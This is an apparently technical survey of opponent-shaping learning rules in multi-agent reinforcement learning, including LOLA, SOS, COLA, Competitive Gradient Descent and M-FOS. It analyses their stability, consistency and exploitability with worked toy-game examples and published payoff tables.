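When both riders are naive, rider 1 follows the slope of L₁ in x, which is 2s − 2. Rider 2's slope is the same, so both stop at s = 1, where the joint loss is 0. That is already worse than the best the pair could do.

A LOLA rider also counts its effect on the partner's next step. Let α be both the step size and the look-ahead rate. If rider 1 pushes one unit harder, rider 2's slope rises by 2, and a naive rider 2 would respond by easing off by an extra 2α. Each unit by which rider 2 eases off lowers rider 1's loss by 2s. Pushing harder therefore has an extra value of 4αs, and the slope that rider 1 follows becomes

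2s − 2 − 4αs

This is zero at s = 1/(1 − 2α). With α = 0.1, the total s is 1.25, and the joint loss is 2 × 1.5625 − 2 × 1.25 = 0.625.

That is the rule as Foerster and colleagues wrote it. Restoring the anticipation term, as Letcher and colleagues did, moves the resting point to (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α), and Hutter's version, which also does without the Taylor expansion, has a resting point of its own. For α = 0.1 the versions compare as follows:

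| Rule used by both riders | x + y | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint outcome | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Naive learning | 1.00 | 0 |
| LOLA without the anticipation term | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| LOLA without a Taylor expansion | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| LOLA with the anticipation term | 1.33 | 0.89 |

All the LOLA versions do worse than naive learning, and they get worse as α increases. In the original version, the fixed point disappears at α = 1/2, and beyond that the two riders push against each other harder and harder.

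The same push succeeds against a naive partner. With α = 0.1 and the original rule, the total force settles at about 1.11, but the LOLA rider's force keeps rising by 0.022 per step while the naive rider's falls by the same amount. The LOLA rider's loss therefore falls by 0.044 per step and the naive rider's rises by the same amount, without limit. When both riders use LOLA, each pushes for this gain, but neither backs down, so neither gets it. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

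### Stable fixed points

Letcher and colleagues describe the general problem using the idea of a stable fixed point. Let ξ be the vector that combines each player's gradient of its own loss. A fixed point is a set of parameters at which ξ is zero, so naive learners would stay there. Let H be the matrix of derivatives of ξ with respect to all players' parameters. The fixed point is stable if H is positive semi-definite there, which means that uᵀHu is at least zero for every small displacement u. If the players are moved slightly off a stable fixed point in any direction, their gradients do not push them further away.

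A Nash equilibrium need not be a stable fixed point. Suppose two players share the loss xy, one controlling x and the other y. At x = y = 0 neither can improve alone, so the point is a Nash equilibrium. But if one player increases x while the other decreases y, their shared loss falls without limit. H has a negative eigenvalue at this point, so the point is not a stable fixed point. It is a strict saddle, which is a fixed point where H has an eigenvalue with a negative real part.

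LOLA can fail to preserve stable fixed points because the shaping term need not be zero when ξ is. At a fixed point, no agent can reduce its loss by slightly changing its own parameters, but it may still benefit from a change in the other agent's. In the tandem game at s = 1, each rider's loss would fall at a rate of 2 per unit of force if the other eased off. The shaping term therefore makes each rider push harder to induce the other to ease off, which moves the pair away from the fixed point.

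Leaving a fixed point can also be an advantage, because some equilibria, such as mutual defection, are bad for both agents. A method that preserves all the fixed points of naive learning needs another way to avoid these equilibria.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues' remedy is Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which mixes LOLA with LookAhead, their name for Zhang and Lesser's older rule. A LookAhead agent adds only the anticipation term to its naive gradient. In terms of losses, agent 1 follows

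∇₁L₁ − α (∇₁∇₂L₁) ∇₂L₂

When ξ is zero, both terms of the LookAhead update are zero, so LookAhead preserves every fixed point. It also prevents the circling seen in matching pennies. In the simplest zero-sum game, with losses xy and −xy, each naive step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + α². A LookAhead step multiplies it by 1 − α² + α⁴, which is below 1 for any α between 0 and 1. However, LookAhead gives agents no incentive to reciprocate.

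SOS adds back a fraction p of the shaping term. Let ξ₀ be the LookAhead gradient of all agents together, and S the shaping terms of all agents, −α(∇₁∇₂L₂)∇₂L₁ in agent 1's case. The update is

θ ← θ − α(ξ₀ + pS)

with p = 0 giving LookAhead and p = 1 giving LOLA with its anticipation term. SOS recalculates p at every step as the smaller of two numbers.

- p₁ keeps the update from turning against LookAhead. If S and ξ₀ point in broadly the same direction (S·ξ₀ ≥ 0), p₁ is 1. Otherwise p₁ is the smaller of 1 and −a‖ξ₀‖²/(S·ξ₀), where a is a constant between 0 and 1. This ensures that the combined gradient keeps at least a share 1 − a of its component along ξ₀.
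- p₂ fades out the shaping near fixed points. If the length of ξ is below a second constant b, p₂ is ‖ξ‖². Otherwise it is 1.

Suppose two riders start at s = 4/3. LOLA with the anticipation term stays there at α = 0.1, because each rider's shaping term of −0.533 cancels the LookAhead gradient of 0.533. With a = b = 0.5, SOS sets p to 0.5, which leaves each rider a gradient of 0.267, so both ease off. As s approaches 1, p shrinks towards zero and the riders settle at s = 1.

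Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough, that it can converge only to fixed points, and that from a random start it almost surely avoids nearby strict saddles. The convergence proof works because p and its slope are both zero at a fixed point, so SOS behaves just like LookAhead very close to one. All these results require α to be small enough, but they don't include a general formula for how small. The convergence theorem also requires H to be invertible. H is not invertible in the tandem game, SOS's showcase example, because the fixed points form a line, so the evidence that SOS converges there is experimental.

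Over 300 runs of that experiment at α = 0.1, SOS brought the average loss per rider to 0 and LOLA to 4/9, as the algebra predicts. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS pairs mostly learned tit-for-tat and scored almost the same as LOLA pairs. Two other stabilising methods, like LookAhead, mostly ended in defection. The authors set b to a low 0.1 in this game so that the agents would not get stuck at poor fixed points, so SOS's success here depends on keeping the stabilising part inactive until late in training.

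A further test used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates data and a second is trained to distinguish it from real data. The task was to reproduce a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. Naive learning kept jumping between a few of them, and LookAhead covered them all, but slowly. SOS and LOLA both reproduced the mixture within 8,000 iterations. SOS then remained at that solution, but LOLA often moved away from it after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations.

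When α is not small, SOS has some of LOLA's problems. Willi and colleagues proved that in the zero-sum game with losses xy and −xy, both rules diverge from every starting point other than the equilibrium if α is above 1. They and Hutter both found that pairs of first-order SOS agents crash in Chicken at high look-ahead rates. Hutter attributes this to p₁, which compares the update with the LookAhead gradient instead of the naive one. If both drivers are going straight, each driver's LookAhead gradient is based on a prediction that the other is about to swerve, and if the predicted step is large enough, that gradient also favors going straight.

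(Willi and colleagues also proved that giving the agents a correct model of each other does not by itself preserve stable fixed points.)

### Choosing a learning rule

SOS provides stability, but Hutter paired it with LOLA in the tandem game and found that a LOLA rider exploits an SOS rider. Two SOS riders do better than two LOLA riders, but each rider does better with LOLA than with SOS, whichever rule the partner uses. The choice between the rules is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which choosing LOLA amounts to defecting. Hutter also points out that the original SOS uses one p for all agents, which requires them to coordinate. In his experiments, each agent calculates its own p.

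LOLA could lead a responder in the ultimatum game to reject unfair offers, but an SOS responder always learns to accept them. The responder has a single parameter, so its SOS update must have the same sign as LookAhead's, and it cannot give up money now to influence the proposer.

For Chicken, Lu and colleagues' averages give the payoffs from choosing between naive learning and LOLA, with the row player's first:

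| | Other uses naive learning | Other uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learning** | 0, 0 | −0.97, 0.94 |
| **LOLA** | 0.94, −0.97 | −85.96, −85.96 |

This is almost exactly the payoff table of Chicken, with naive learning in place of swerving. LOLA is hard to exploit in this game, and even M-FOS ended up yielding to it unless M-FOS could choose its own starting policy. But two LOLA agents crash because neither yields, and this same refusal to yield protects a LOLA agent from other rules. Foerster and colleagues concluded from the iterated prisoner's dilemma that a pair of LOLA agents may be a stable equilibrium among gradient-based rules. In Chicken the pair is not stable, since either player would lose far less by going back to naive learning.

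A learning rule that earns more than its rivals is likely to spread, and as it spreads, it meets copies of itself more often. A tournament against other algorithms can leave out these games. Lee and colleagues rank learning rules on self-play separately from their overall score. When they trained their own rule, they used self-play for 40% of the initial training and gave both copies the average of their two payoffs, so the rule gained nothing by beating its copy.

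## Second-order LOLA and the regress of anticipation

LOLA exploits a naive learner by predicting its next step. But LOLA is itself a fixed rule, so another agent could predict LOLA's next step and perhaps exploit it in the same way. Foerster and colleagues built such an agent, second-order LOLA, and reported that it gained nothing. They based their claim that LOLA is robust against higher-order gradient methods on this one experiment.

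### The experiment

A first-order LOLA agent assumes that its opponent takes the naive step η∇₂V₂. A second-order agent assumes that its opponent takes a LOLA step. If all rates equal η, this is

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂ + η² (∇₂∇₁V₁) ∇₁V₂

The second part is the opponent's shaping term, its attempt to steer agent 1. Agent 1 differentiates the whole step with respect to its own parameters. The shaping term already contains a second derivative, so the result contains third derivatives, which measure how agent 1 could change the opponent's influence over it. Estimates of third derivatives from sampled play are very noisy, so Foerster and colleagues ran second-order LOLA only in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact returns.

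These are the average payoffs per round, with the row player's first:

| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |
| **Second-order LOLA** | −1.46, −1.46 | −1.17, −1.14 | not reported |

Suppose each player chooses a learning rule and then receives the payoff in the table. LOLA is a better choice than naive learning against all three opponents, earning 0.71, 0.50 and 0.32 more.

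Moving up from LOLA to second-order LOLA against a LOLA opponent costs the player 0.13 and the opponent 0.10. LOLA is therefore the best of the three replies to LOLA, and a pair of LOLA agents is an equilibrium of this table whatever the missing cell contains. (There could be a second equilibrium, if two second-order agents earn more than −1.14 each.)

The second-order agent models a naive learner incorrectly, because it expects the learner to try to shape it. It earns 0.18 less than LOLA does against the same learner, and the learner earns 0.08 more than it would against LOLA. The two agents split the gain from cooperation equally.

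In the same paper, the rewards of 50 LOLA pairs had a standard deviation of 0.19, which would give an average over 50 runs a standard error of about 0.03. The gap between −1.14 and −1.17 is no larger than that, so it is too small to conclude that LOLA beats second-order LOLA. The drop from −1.04 to −1.17 is more substantial, but it need not mean that any pairs settled on unequal payoffs. Roughly the same drop would occur if 15% of the pairs ended in mutual defection instead of 4%.

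### How a better model can earn less

The second-order agent can do worse than LOLA even though it models LOLA correctly and LOLA models it incorrectly. The tandem game, in which each rider wants the other to ease off, shows how this can happen.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and the version of LOLA without a Taylor expansion, each extra unit of total force lowers a naive rider's next step by 0.2 and a LOLA rider's by only 0.128. A LOLA rider assumes its partner is naive, so it expects the partner to give way when it pushes. A second-order rider assumes its partner uses LOLA and will give way less, so it pushes less. When the two are paired, the total force settles at about 1.21, but the second-order rider keeps easing off by 0.013 per step while the LOLA rider pushes harder by the same amount. As a result, the second-order rider's loss rises without limit and the LOLA rider's falls.

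LOLA doesn't give way because it wrongly assumes its opponent is a naive learner, so an opponent that correctly predicts this gives way instead. The second-order rider also does worse than a LOLA rider against a naive rider, gaining less than half as much per step. The published payoffs don't show whether the same mechanism operates in the prisoner's dilemma, but second-order LOLA does worse than LOLA there too, against both naive and LOLA opponents.

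### What the experiment leaves open

Foerster and colleagues tried one game, one step size (0.5) and one extra level of anticipation, all with exact values. They call the results encouraging and write that a proof is beyond the scope of their work. The step size alone could matter a good deal, because the behaviour of LOLA pairs depends heavily on the look-ahead rate.

A second-order agent has a more elaborate model of the opponent's next step, but like LOLA it plans only one step ahead. The experiment therefore can't rule out an exploiter that plans many steps ahead. Foerster and colleagues wrote that there should be ways to exploit LOLA learners unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium learning strategy, and they wanted to test adversaries that use global search instead of gradients. In slides from 2018, they still listed adversarial update rules and proofs among LOLA's open challenges. M-FOS,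 which has a longer horizon, later exploited LOLA.

### Higher orders and consistency

Two second-order agents are again wrong about each other, since each takes the other for a first-order agent. A third-order agent would be right about a second-order one and wrong about its own copy, and so on. Willi and colleagues studied this whole sequence, which they call higher-order LOLA or HOLA. In terms of losses, and with a single rate α for the step and the look-ahead, agent 1's step at order n + 1 is

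h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)

and agent 2's is the mirror image. Order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is LOLA.

If the steps settle down as n grows, the difference between what an agent assumes and what its copy does shrinks to nothing. Willi and colleagues turn this into a definition. Two update functions f₁ and f₂ are consistent if, for all parameters,

f₁ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = −α ∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

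Updates are consistent when the update that each agent assumes for the other is the one the other actually makes. Researchers have proved that if higher-order LOLA (HOLA) and its derivatives converge, the limit is consistent.

The tandem game is simple enough to follow order by order. Let kₙ be the amount by which a rider of order n reduces its step for each extra unit of total force. Then k₀ = 2α, and each further order follows from the one before:

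kₙ₊₁ = 2α(1 − kₙ)²

For α = 0.1 this gives 0.2, 0.128, 0.152, 0.144 and so on, closing in on 0.146. Pairs of riders of the same order come to rest as follows:

| Order | Total force | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| Limit | 1.17 | 0.40 |

Successive orders of LOLA alternate between overshooting and correcting for it, so the effect of adding one level is weak evidence of the effect of adding the next. This is another reason for caution about the 2018 experiment.

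The sequence converges only if α is below 3/8. At α = 0.5, k alternates between 1 and 0. At α = 1, Willi and colleagues proved that the steps themselves grow without bound. If the riders start at the stable total of 1 with this learning rate, naive riders stay there, but each additional order of anticipation takes the riders further from it. LOLA riders each add 4 units of force, second-order riders 12 and third-order riders 28.

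### The Competitive Gradient Descent correction

Even where HOLA converges, every new order needs a higher derivative. For a time there seemed to be a shortcut. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, proposed a rule in which the two agents' steps form a Nash equilibrium of a simplified local game. That game keeps the slopes of each loss and the interaction between the two agents' parameters, and it penalises long steps. It has a single equilibrium, with a formula:

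Δθ = −α (I + αH₀)⁻¹ ξ

Here ξ contains both agents' gradients, as before, and H₀ contains the mixed derivatives ∇₁∇₂L₁ and ∇₂∇₁L₂. For small α, one can write the inverse as a series:

Δθ = −α (ξ − αH₀ξ + α²H₀²ξ − …)

The first term of the series is the naive step. The sum of the first two terms is the best reply to an opponent who takes the naive step, the sum of the first three is the best reply to an opponent who replies in that way, and so on. Schäfer and Anandkumar described this as "what I think that they think that I think". They stated that the series recovers higher-order LOLA and that its first two terms coincide with LOLA. If so, a single matrix inversion would give the consistent update.

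Willi and colleagues proved that this is wrong. The first two terms are LookAhead, the older rule that anticipates without shaping, and the full series is higher-order LookAhead. Each agent replies to the step it expects from the other but treats that step as a constant when it differentiates, so it ignores its own influence on the step. The error is understandable because, in zero-sum games, the two-term rule does match LOLA as Foerster and colleagues wrote it, and Schäfer and Anandkumar proved their convergence results for such games.

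In other games the two rules lead to different outcomes. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Competitive Gradient Descent ends in mutual defection even at a rate of 1, where LOLA learns tit-for-tat. In the tandem game, Competitive Gradient Descent does better than LOLA, and the riders settle at a total of 1 for every value of α, with a joint loss of 0.

*K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar recursion to neural network policies. At each level, every agent recomputes its step from the same starting parameters, in response to the others' steps at the level below. The paper proves that the steps converge if the step size is below 1/(L(n − 1)), where n is the number of agents and L limits how fast one agent's gradient can change with the others' parameters. For the tandem game this bound is 1/2, compared with 3/8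 for HOLA.

The main tests of the method were StarCraft battles, in which a team of agents shares a goal, and simulated robots whose limbs are controlled by different agents. Most of the benefit came from the first round of anticipation, and computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of levels. In one set of StarCraft maps, the method outperformed POLA, the variant of LOLA from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, on all but one. The learners in these tasks have no conflicting interests, so the tasks favour a method that coordinates learning steps and offer little scope for one that creates incentives to reciprocate.

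### COLA

With no formula for the consistent update, Willi and colleagues trained neural networks to find it. In their method, Consistent LOLA or COLA, two small networks take both agents' parameters as input, and each puts out one agent's step. The consistency loss measures how far the two outputs are from satisfying the definition:

‖f₁ + α∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)‖ + ‖f₂ + α∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)‖

Training adjusts the networks to reduce the average loss over random pairs of policies. The trained networks then serve as the learning rule for two agents in the game. COLA needs only second derivatives, and it can find a consistent pair of updates at rates where HOLA diverges.

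The networks must learn the right step for every combination of the two agents' parameters. This is feasible in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the agents have ten parameters in total, but a neural network policy has thousands. Willi and colleagues leave larger policies and games with more than two players to future work.

The table gives average consistency losses at a low and a high look-ahead rate, combining results that Willi and colleagues report separately for each game. Losses are not comparable between games because they depend on payoff size.

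| Game | Rate | LOLA | Fourth-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0.03 | 0.002 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 |
| | 1 | 39.56 | 381.21 | 1.06 |
| Matching pennies (one round) | 1 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | 10 | 0.06 | 6.56 | 0.002 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | 1.1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Chicken (one round) | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0005 |
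| | 0.5 | 643 | 4,320 | 0.03 |

Raising the order of LOLA makes it far more consistent at the low rates but less consistent at the high rates. The rate at which the effect reverses depends heavily on the game, ranging from between 0.01 and 0.05 in Chicken to between 1 and 5 in matching pennies. COLA works at the high rates too, with the partial exception of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where it never gets very close to consistency and its loss at a rate of 0.03 is 80 times that of ordinary LOLA.

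### What consistent agents do

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA and the other methods that Willi and colleagues compared all defect at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1, COLA pairs earn close to the best possible total. Their policy resembles a noisy tit-for-tat, though the paper's introduction says that COLA does not find tit-for-tat. HOLA diverges at this rate and earns poor payoffs. Ordinary LOLA already cooperates at the same rate, so consistency brings no improvement in the game LOLA became known for.

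The results in the ultimatum game are better. At a look-ahead rate of 0.2, every method ends with the uneven split. At a rate of 5, COLA reliably reaches the even split, but LOLA, SOS, fourth-order LOLA and Competitive Gradient Descent do not.

Consistency also helps in zero-sum games. In matching pennies, COLA converges faster at a rate of 10 than at lower rates, although 10 is too high for most LOLA pairs. In the game with losses xy and −xy, the only linear consistent solution converges at every rate, including those above 1 at which LOLA and SOS fail to converge. With this solution, one step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 2/9 at α = 1 and by 5/81 at α = 2.

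In Chicken at high rates, COLA drivers swerve, while LOLA drivers with the Taylor expansion crash. The COLA drivers' accurate view of each other may not explain this difference, because fourth-order LOLA and first-order LOLA without the Taylor expansion also swerve, even though the table shows that both are inconsistent at a rate of 0.5. Something other than consistency must be keeping those drivers from crashing.

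All these results come from self-play. A COLA agent has an accurate model only of a partner that uses the matching update function. Its model of a naive learner or a LOLA agent would be wrong, much as second-order LOLA's was. Willi and colleagues did not test these pairings, so their results don't show whether a COLA agent could exploit either opponent or be exploited by it.

### Why consistency does not restore stable fixed points

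COLA gives agents correct expectations, but it still fails to stay at stable fixed points, as LOLA does. Letcher and colleagues had traced LOLA's failure to its assumption that the opponent will give way, which suggests that correct expectations would fix it.

In the tandem game, one can solve the consistency equations by hand for update functions that are linear in the total force s. The riders' resting point then satisfies

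s² − s = 2α

The joint loss is therefore exactly 4α. At α = 0.1, this is about half of LOLA's loss but still worse than the naive riders' loss of 0. At α = 1, linear consistent riders, unlike LOLA riders, can converge, but to a joint loss of 4.

The reason is that a consistent rider still responds to pressure. At α = 0.1, it reduces its step by 0.146 for each extra unit of force, compared with 0.2 for a naive rider. Each rider therefore has less to gain from pushing than LOLA assumes, but still has something to gain, so both push. Correct beliefs weaken the incentive to steer the other rider but don't remove it. Competitive Gradient Descent is consistent with this explanation, since its agents anticipate each other to unlimited depth without any shaping and stay at the stable fixed points.

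The equation for s has two solutions, each from a different pair of consistent update functions. At α = 1, each rider's step is −(s − 2)/2 in the first pair and −2(s + 1) in the second. Riders using the first pair settle at s = 2, while those using the second diverge from almost every starting point. If two agents picked rules from different pairs, each could follow a consistent rule and still predict the other's updates wrongly. This may matter little in practice, because Willi and colleagues found that repeated training runs produced nearly the same functions.

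COLA corrects one of LOLA's false assumptions but keeps others. It still treats the opponent's next step as a response to parameters the agent has not yet chosen. Cooijmans and colleagues point out that LOLA-type agents also project only the other agent's update, as if their own parameters would stay fixed. They propose projecting all agents' updates together over more than one step. Willi and colleagues have therefore shown that a wrong model of the opponent's learning rule is not the whole cause of LOLA's instability, but an agent free of all such errors might behave differently.

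*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats the regress more abstractly. It describes ideal Bayesian agents that predict their own future behaviour along with everything else in their environment. The agents need a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent's initial beliefs give some weight to the actual behaviour of everything in the environment, including itself and the other agents. They then come to predict one another consistently, without working through successive orders of anticipation. The theory doesn't supply a gradient rule that could be added to the payoff table above.

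## Opponents that look further ahead than LOLA

LOLA and second-order LOLA both plan only one step ahead. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) to plan across a hundred of its opponent's updates, and reported that it exploits both naive learners and LOLA.

### The meta-game

M-FOS treats the other agent's learning as part of a larger game, the meta-game. One step of the meta-game is a whole episode of the underlying game, followed by the other agent's learning update. In the matrix games a run lasts 100 such steps. The elements are:

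- **State:** the policies both agents used in the last episode, which is ten numbers for two memory-one policies.
- **Action:** the complete policy that M-FOS will use in the next episode.
- **Reward:** M-FOS's return in that episode.

A small neural network, the meta-policy, maps the state to the next policy. Training adjusts this network to increase the total reward over the run, so M-FOS can learn to give up reward early if that lets it get more from the opponent later.

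LOLA has to differentiate through the opponent's update, but M-FOS needs only its rewards and the changes in the policies, so any general-purpose optimiser can train it. Lu and colleagues tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the network, and a genetic algorithm that tests 2,048 randomly altered networks at a time and builds the next generation from the best one.

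M-FOS has two other advantages over LOLA. It can replace its whole policy from one episode to the next, while LOLA changes its policy by gradient steps. It also trains in advance over many simulated runs, usually against the same learning rule it will face in the test, whereas LOLA uses the same formula against every opponent. This training makes M-FOS an exploiter, meaning an agent trained only to earn as much as possible against one particular opponent.

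### How a naive learner ends up below mutual defection

Across 100 updates of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged a payoff of −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. Given the game's payoffs, these averages imply that M-FOS cooperated in about 40% of rounds and the learner in about 95%.

Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS begins a run by playing tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often enough. It then alternates between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner takes only one gradient step per episode, so it is always adapting to a policy that M-FOS has just dropped.

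The earlier example of a learner with a constant cooperation rate q shows why this is so costly. If the shaper returns a share r of the learner's cooperation, the learner earns −2 + (2r − 1)q and its next step is η(2r − 1), where η is now its actual step size. Let η be 0.2, and let the shaper alternate between returning everything and returning nothing:

| Episode | r | q | Learner's payoff | Shaper's payoff | Learner's next step |
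|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 1 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Even | 0 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Average | | 0.9 | −2.1 | −0.6 | |

The learner cooperates least when cooperation pays and most when it doesn't. With these swings, it always falls short of −2 by half its step size, so a learner that takes smaller steps loses less. (In this simple model the shaper would do a little better by holding a fully cooperative learner at r just above one half, which earns it almost −0.5. The example explains the learner's loss, but not why M-FOS prefers to switch.)

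Other groups have reproduced M-FOS's gain. Cooijmans and colleagues trained 30 meta-policies with the original code and measured −0.56 for M-FOS and −2.02 (standard error 0.06) for the learner. Lee and colleagues got −0.48 and −2.17 in a check with two training runs. It is less certain that the learner always ends up below mutual defection, because −2.02 is within one standard error of the mutual defection score of −2.

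### A responder that adapts at once

Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a look-ahead best responder, which has no delay for M-FOS to exploit. This opponent is given M-FOS's next policy before the episode starts, then takes a thousand gradient steps to find the best reply. M-FOS averaged −0.71, and its policy was close to the extortionate strategies of Press and Dyson.

If the responder always cooperated, M-FOS's score of −0.71 means that M-FOS cooperated 71% of the time and the responder scored −1.58. Relative to mutual defection, M-FOS would have gained three times as much as the responder. A best responder can always get at least −2 by defecting, so no policy could have earned M-FOS much more than −0.5 against it.

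### Exploiting LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma

M-FOS averaged −0.73 against LOLA, which averaged −2.09. By the same arithmetic as before, LOLA cooperated in about 82% of rounds and M-FOS in about 36%. Lu and colleagues describe M-FOS as the first learning algorithm to exploit LOLA, and contrast it with second-order LOLA, which gained nothing.

Their main results list whichever optimiser did better against each opponent. The appendix gives the two separately, with M-FOS's payoff first:

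| M-FOS trained with | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.51, −2.14 | −1.03, −1.02 |
| Genetic algorithm | −0.75, −1.69 | −0.73, −2.09 |

Only the version trained with the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA. The PPO version reached near-complete mutual cooperation, as did M-FOS in Cooijmans and colleagues' rerun, where both sides earned −1.02. The optimiser also matters against the naive learner. The genetic algorithm version took a larger share but left the learner with −1.69, more than the −1.98 it would have earned against another naive learner.

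Despite these failures, LOLA is exploitable if even one search finds a profitable strategy against it. But the evidence for such a strategy in the prisoner's dilemma comes from one set of ten runs, and the PPO results suggest that it is hard to find.

An exploiter also needs to train against the right opponents. In Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournament, M-FOS had trained only against naive learners, and it barely outscored a version of LOLA that models its opponent. M-FOS scored 1.66 per round to LOLA's 1.53, in a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 3.

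An M-FOS agent can learn to cooperate with another M-FOS agent, but this needs a special training schedule. Two M-FOS agents that train against each other from scratch are independent learners in the meta-game, so they face the usual problems of independent learning. Lu and colleagues therefore began by pairing each agent with naive learners and gradually replaced these with another M-FOS agent. The resulting pairs averaged −1.01 and mostly played tit-for-tat.

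### Matching pennies

The evidence that LOLA is exploitable is stronger in matching pennies. M-FOS won 0.19 per round from LOLA when trained with PPO and 0.10 when trained with the genetic algorithm. It also won 0.19 in Cooijmans and colleagues' rerun, and 0.16 in Lee and colleagues' tournament against the version of LOLA with opponent modelling.

The shaping term's pull towards even odds does not protect LOLA here, as a one-round version of the game shows. Let a and b measure how strongly the shaper and the learner favour heads, from −1 for always tails to 1 for always heads. The shaper wins when the coins match, so it gains ab per round on average.

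A naive learner changes b by −ηa after each episode. Suppose η is 0.2 and b starts at 0.1. The shaper plays heads throughout one episode and wins 0.1, and the learner moves b to −0.1. The shaper then plays tails throughout the next episode and wins 0.1 again, which returns b to 0.1, so the cycle can repeat forever.

A LOLA learner with a look-ahead rate of 1 changes b by −0.2(a + b). The −0.2b term, which the naive learner lacks, pulls b towards zero, but the −0.2a term still carries it past zero. b ends up alternating between 0.11 and −0.11, and the shaper wins 0.11 per round, slightly more than it wins from the naive learner. The pull towards even odds helps against an opponent that moves gradually, as LOLA assumes, but the shaper jumps from one extreme to the other.

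The shaper in this example needs access to the learner's next policy and the freedom to switch its own, but it doesn't need a long horizon. Second-order LOLA also has access to LOLA's next step, but it can respond only with a gradient step.

### Chicken and the first move

In Chicken, the winner depends on which player can commit first. M-FOS and its opponent normally both start each run with a random policy. After one update LOLA usually goes straight, and M-FOS learns to swerve. M-FOS averaged −0.94 and LOLA 0.87.

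When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its starting policy, the result reversed, with M-FOS earning an average of 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. The two payoffs add up to less than zero only in a crash, when they total −200, so these averages imply a crash in about one round out of 200. In the other rounds, M-FOS almost always went straight while LOLA swerved.

M-FOS can win only if it makes its threat before LOLA's first update. Otherwise it does better by giving way, and a longer horizon helps it predict that LOLA won't give way.

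### Larger policies

The neural network policies in the Coin Game are too large for M-FOS to take as input or output directly, so Lu and colleagues split M-FOS into two networks. One summarises the moves of the last episode in a short vector, and the other uses this vector to play the next episode. M-FOS has access to the game and its outcomes but not to the opponent's parameters.

M-FOS scored 44.26 against a naive learner trained with PPO, which scored −24.62. Two such learners scored 4.25 each against each other, and two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each. Against M-FOS, the naive learner picked up more coins of its own colour as the run went on. Their combined score was 19.6, compared with 8.5 for two naive learners, but M-FOS received more than the whole increase.

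Naive learners can therefore still be exploited when policies are larger and data is sampled. Lu and colleagues didn't test LOLA in this game because earlier work had found that its sampled version achieved little even in a simplified one. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* attributes M-FOS's difficulty in scaling further to its two-part design. A successor called SHAPER merges the two parts into one recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step.

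### A long horizon with a single choice

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a method, Meta-MAPG, that looks more than one update ahead. Meta-MAPG chooses only the agent's starting policy, after which both agents learn naively. It picks the starting policy that gives the highest total return over the whole chain of updates.

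The gradient for the starting policy has three terms. The first is the ordinary policy gradient for the first episode. The second, the own-learning term, accounts for how the starting policy affects the agent's own later policies. The third, the peer-learning term, accounts for how the starting policy affects the other agent's later policies, and it resembles LOLA's shaping term. An earlier method, Meta-PG, has only the first two terms.

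Kim and colleagues show what the peer-learning term adds in a game where the players' returns are xy and −xy. Suppose the opponent starts at y = 1, both agents use a step size of 0.1, and only the return after one update counts. That return is

(x + 0.1)(1 − 0.1x)

The return reaches its maximum of 2.55 at x = 4.95. Meta-PG treats the second factor as fixed, so it keeps raising x as long as that factor is positive. It stops at x = 10, where the return is zero, which is lower than the return of 0.1 at x = 0.

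In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a Meta-MAPG agent learned to cooperate in the first episode and to defect later, as the other agent tried to cooperate. In rock-paper-scissors, it accepted small losses in the first two episodes and won more in later ones. When two agents jointly controlled a running robot, the peer-learning term made almost no difference because the partner was already learning what was best for both.

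Lu and colleagues wanted to compare M-FOS with this approach, but Meta-MAPG covered only seven updates in the prisoner's dilemma. They therefore built M-MAML, a version that uses exact returns and gradients and covers 100 updates. It learned starting policies close to tit-for-tat. Against a naive learner, M-MAML earned −1.25 and the learner earned −1.28, so M-MAML got the learner to cooperate but barely exploited it. Against LOLA, M-MAML scored slightly lower, earning −1.15 to LOLA's −1.04, although it had been trained only against naive learners.

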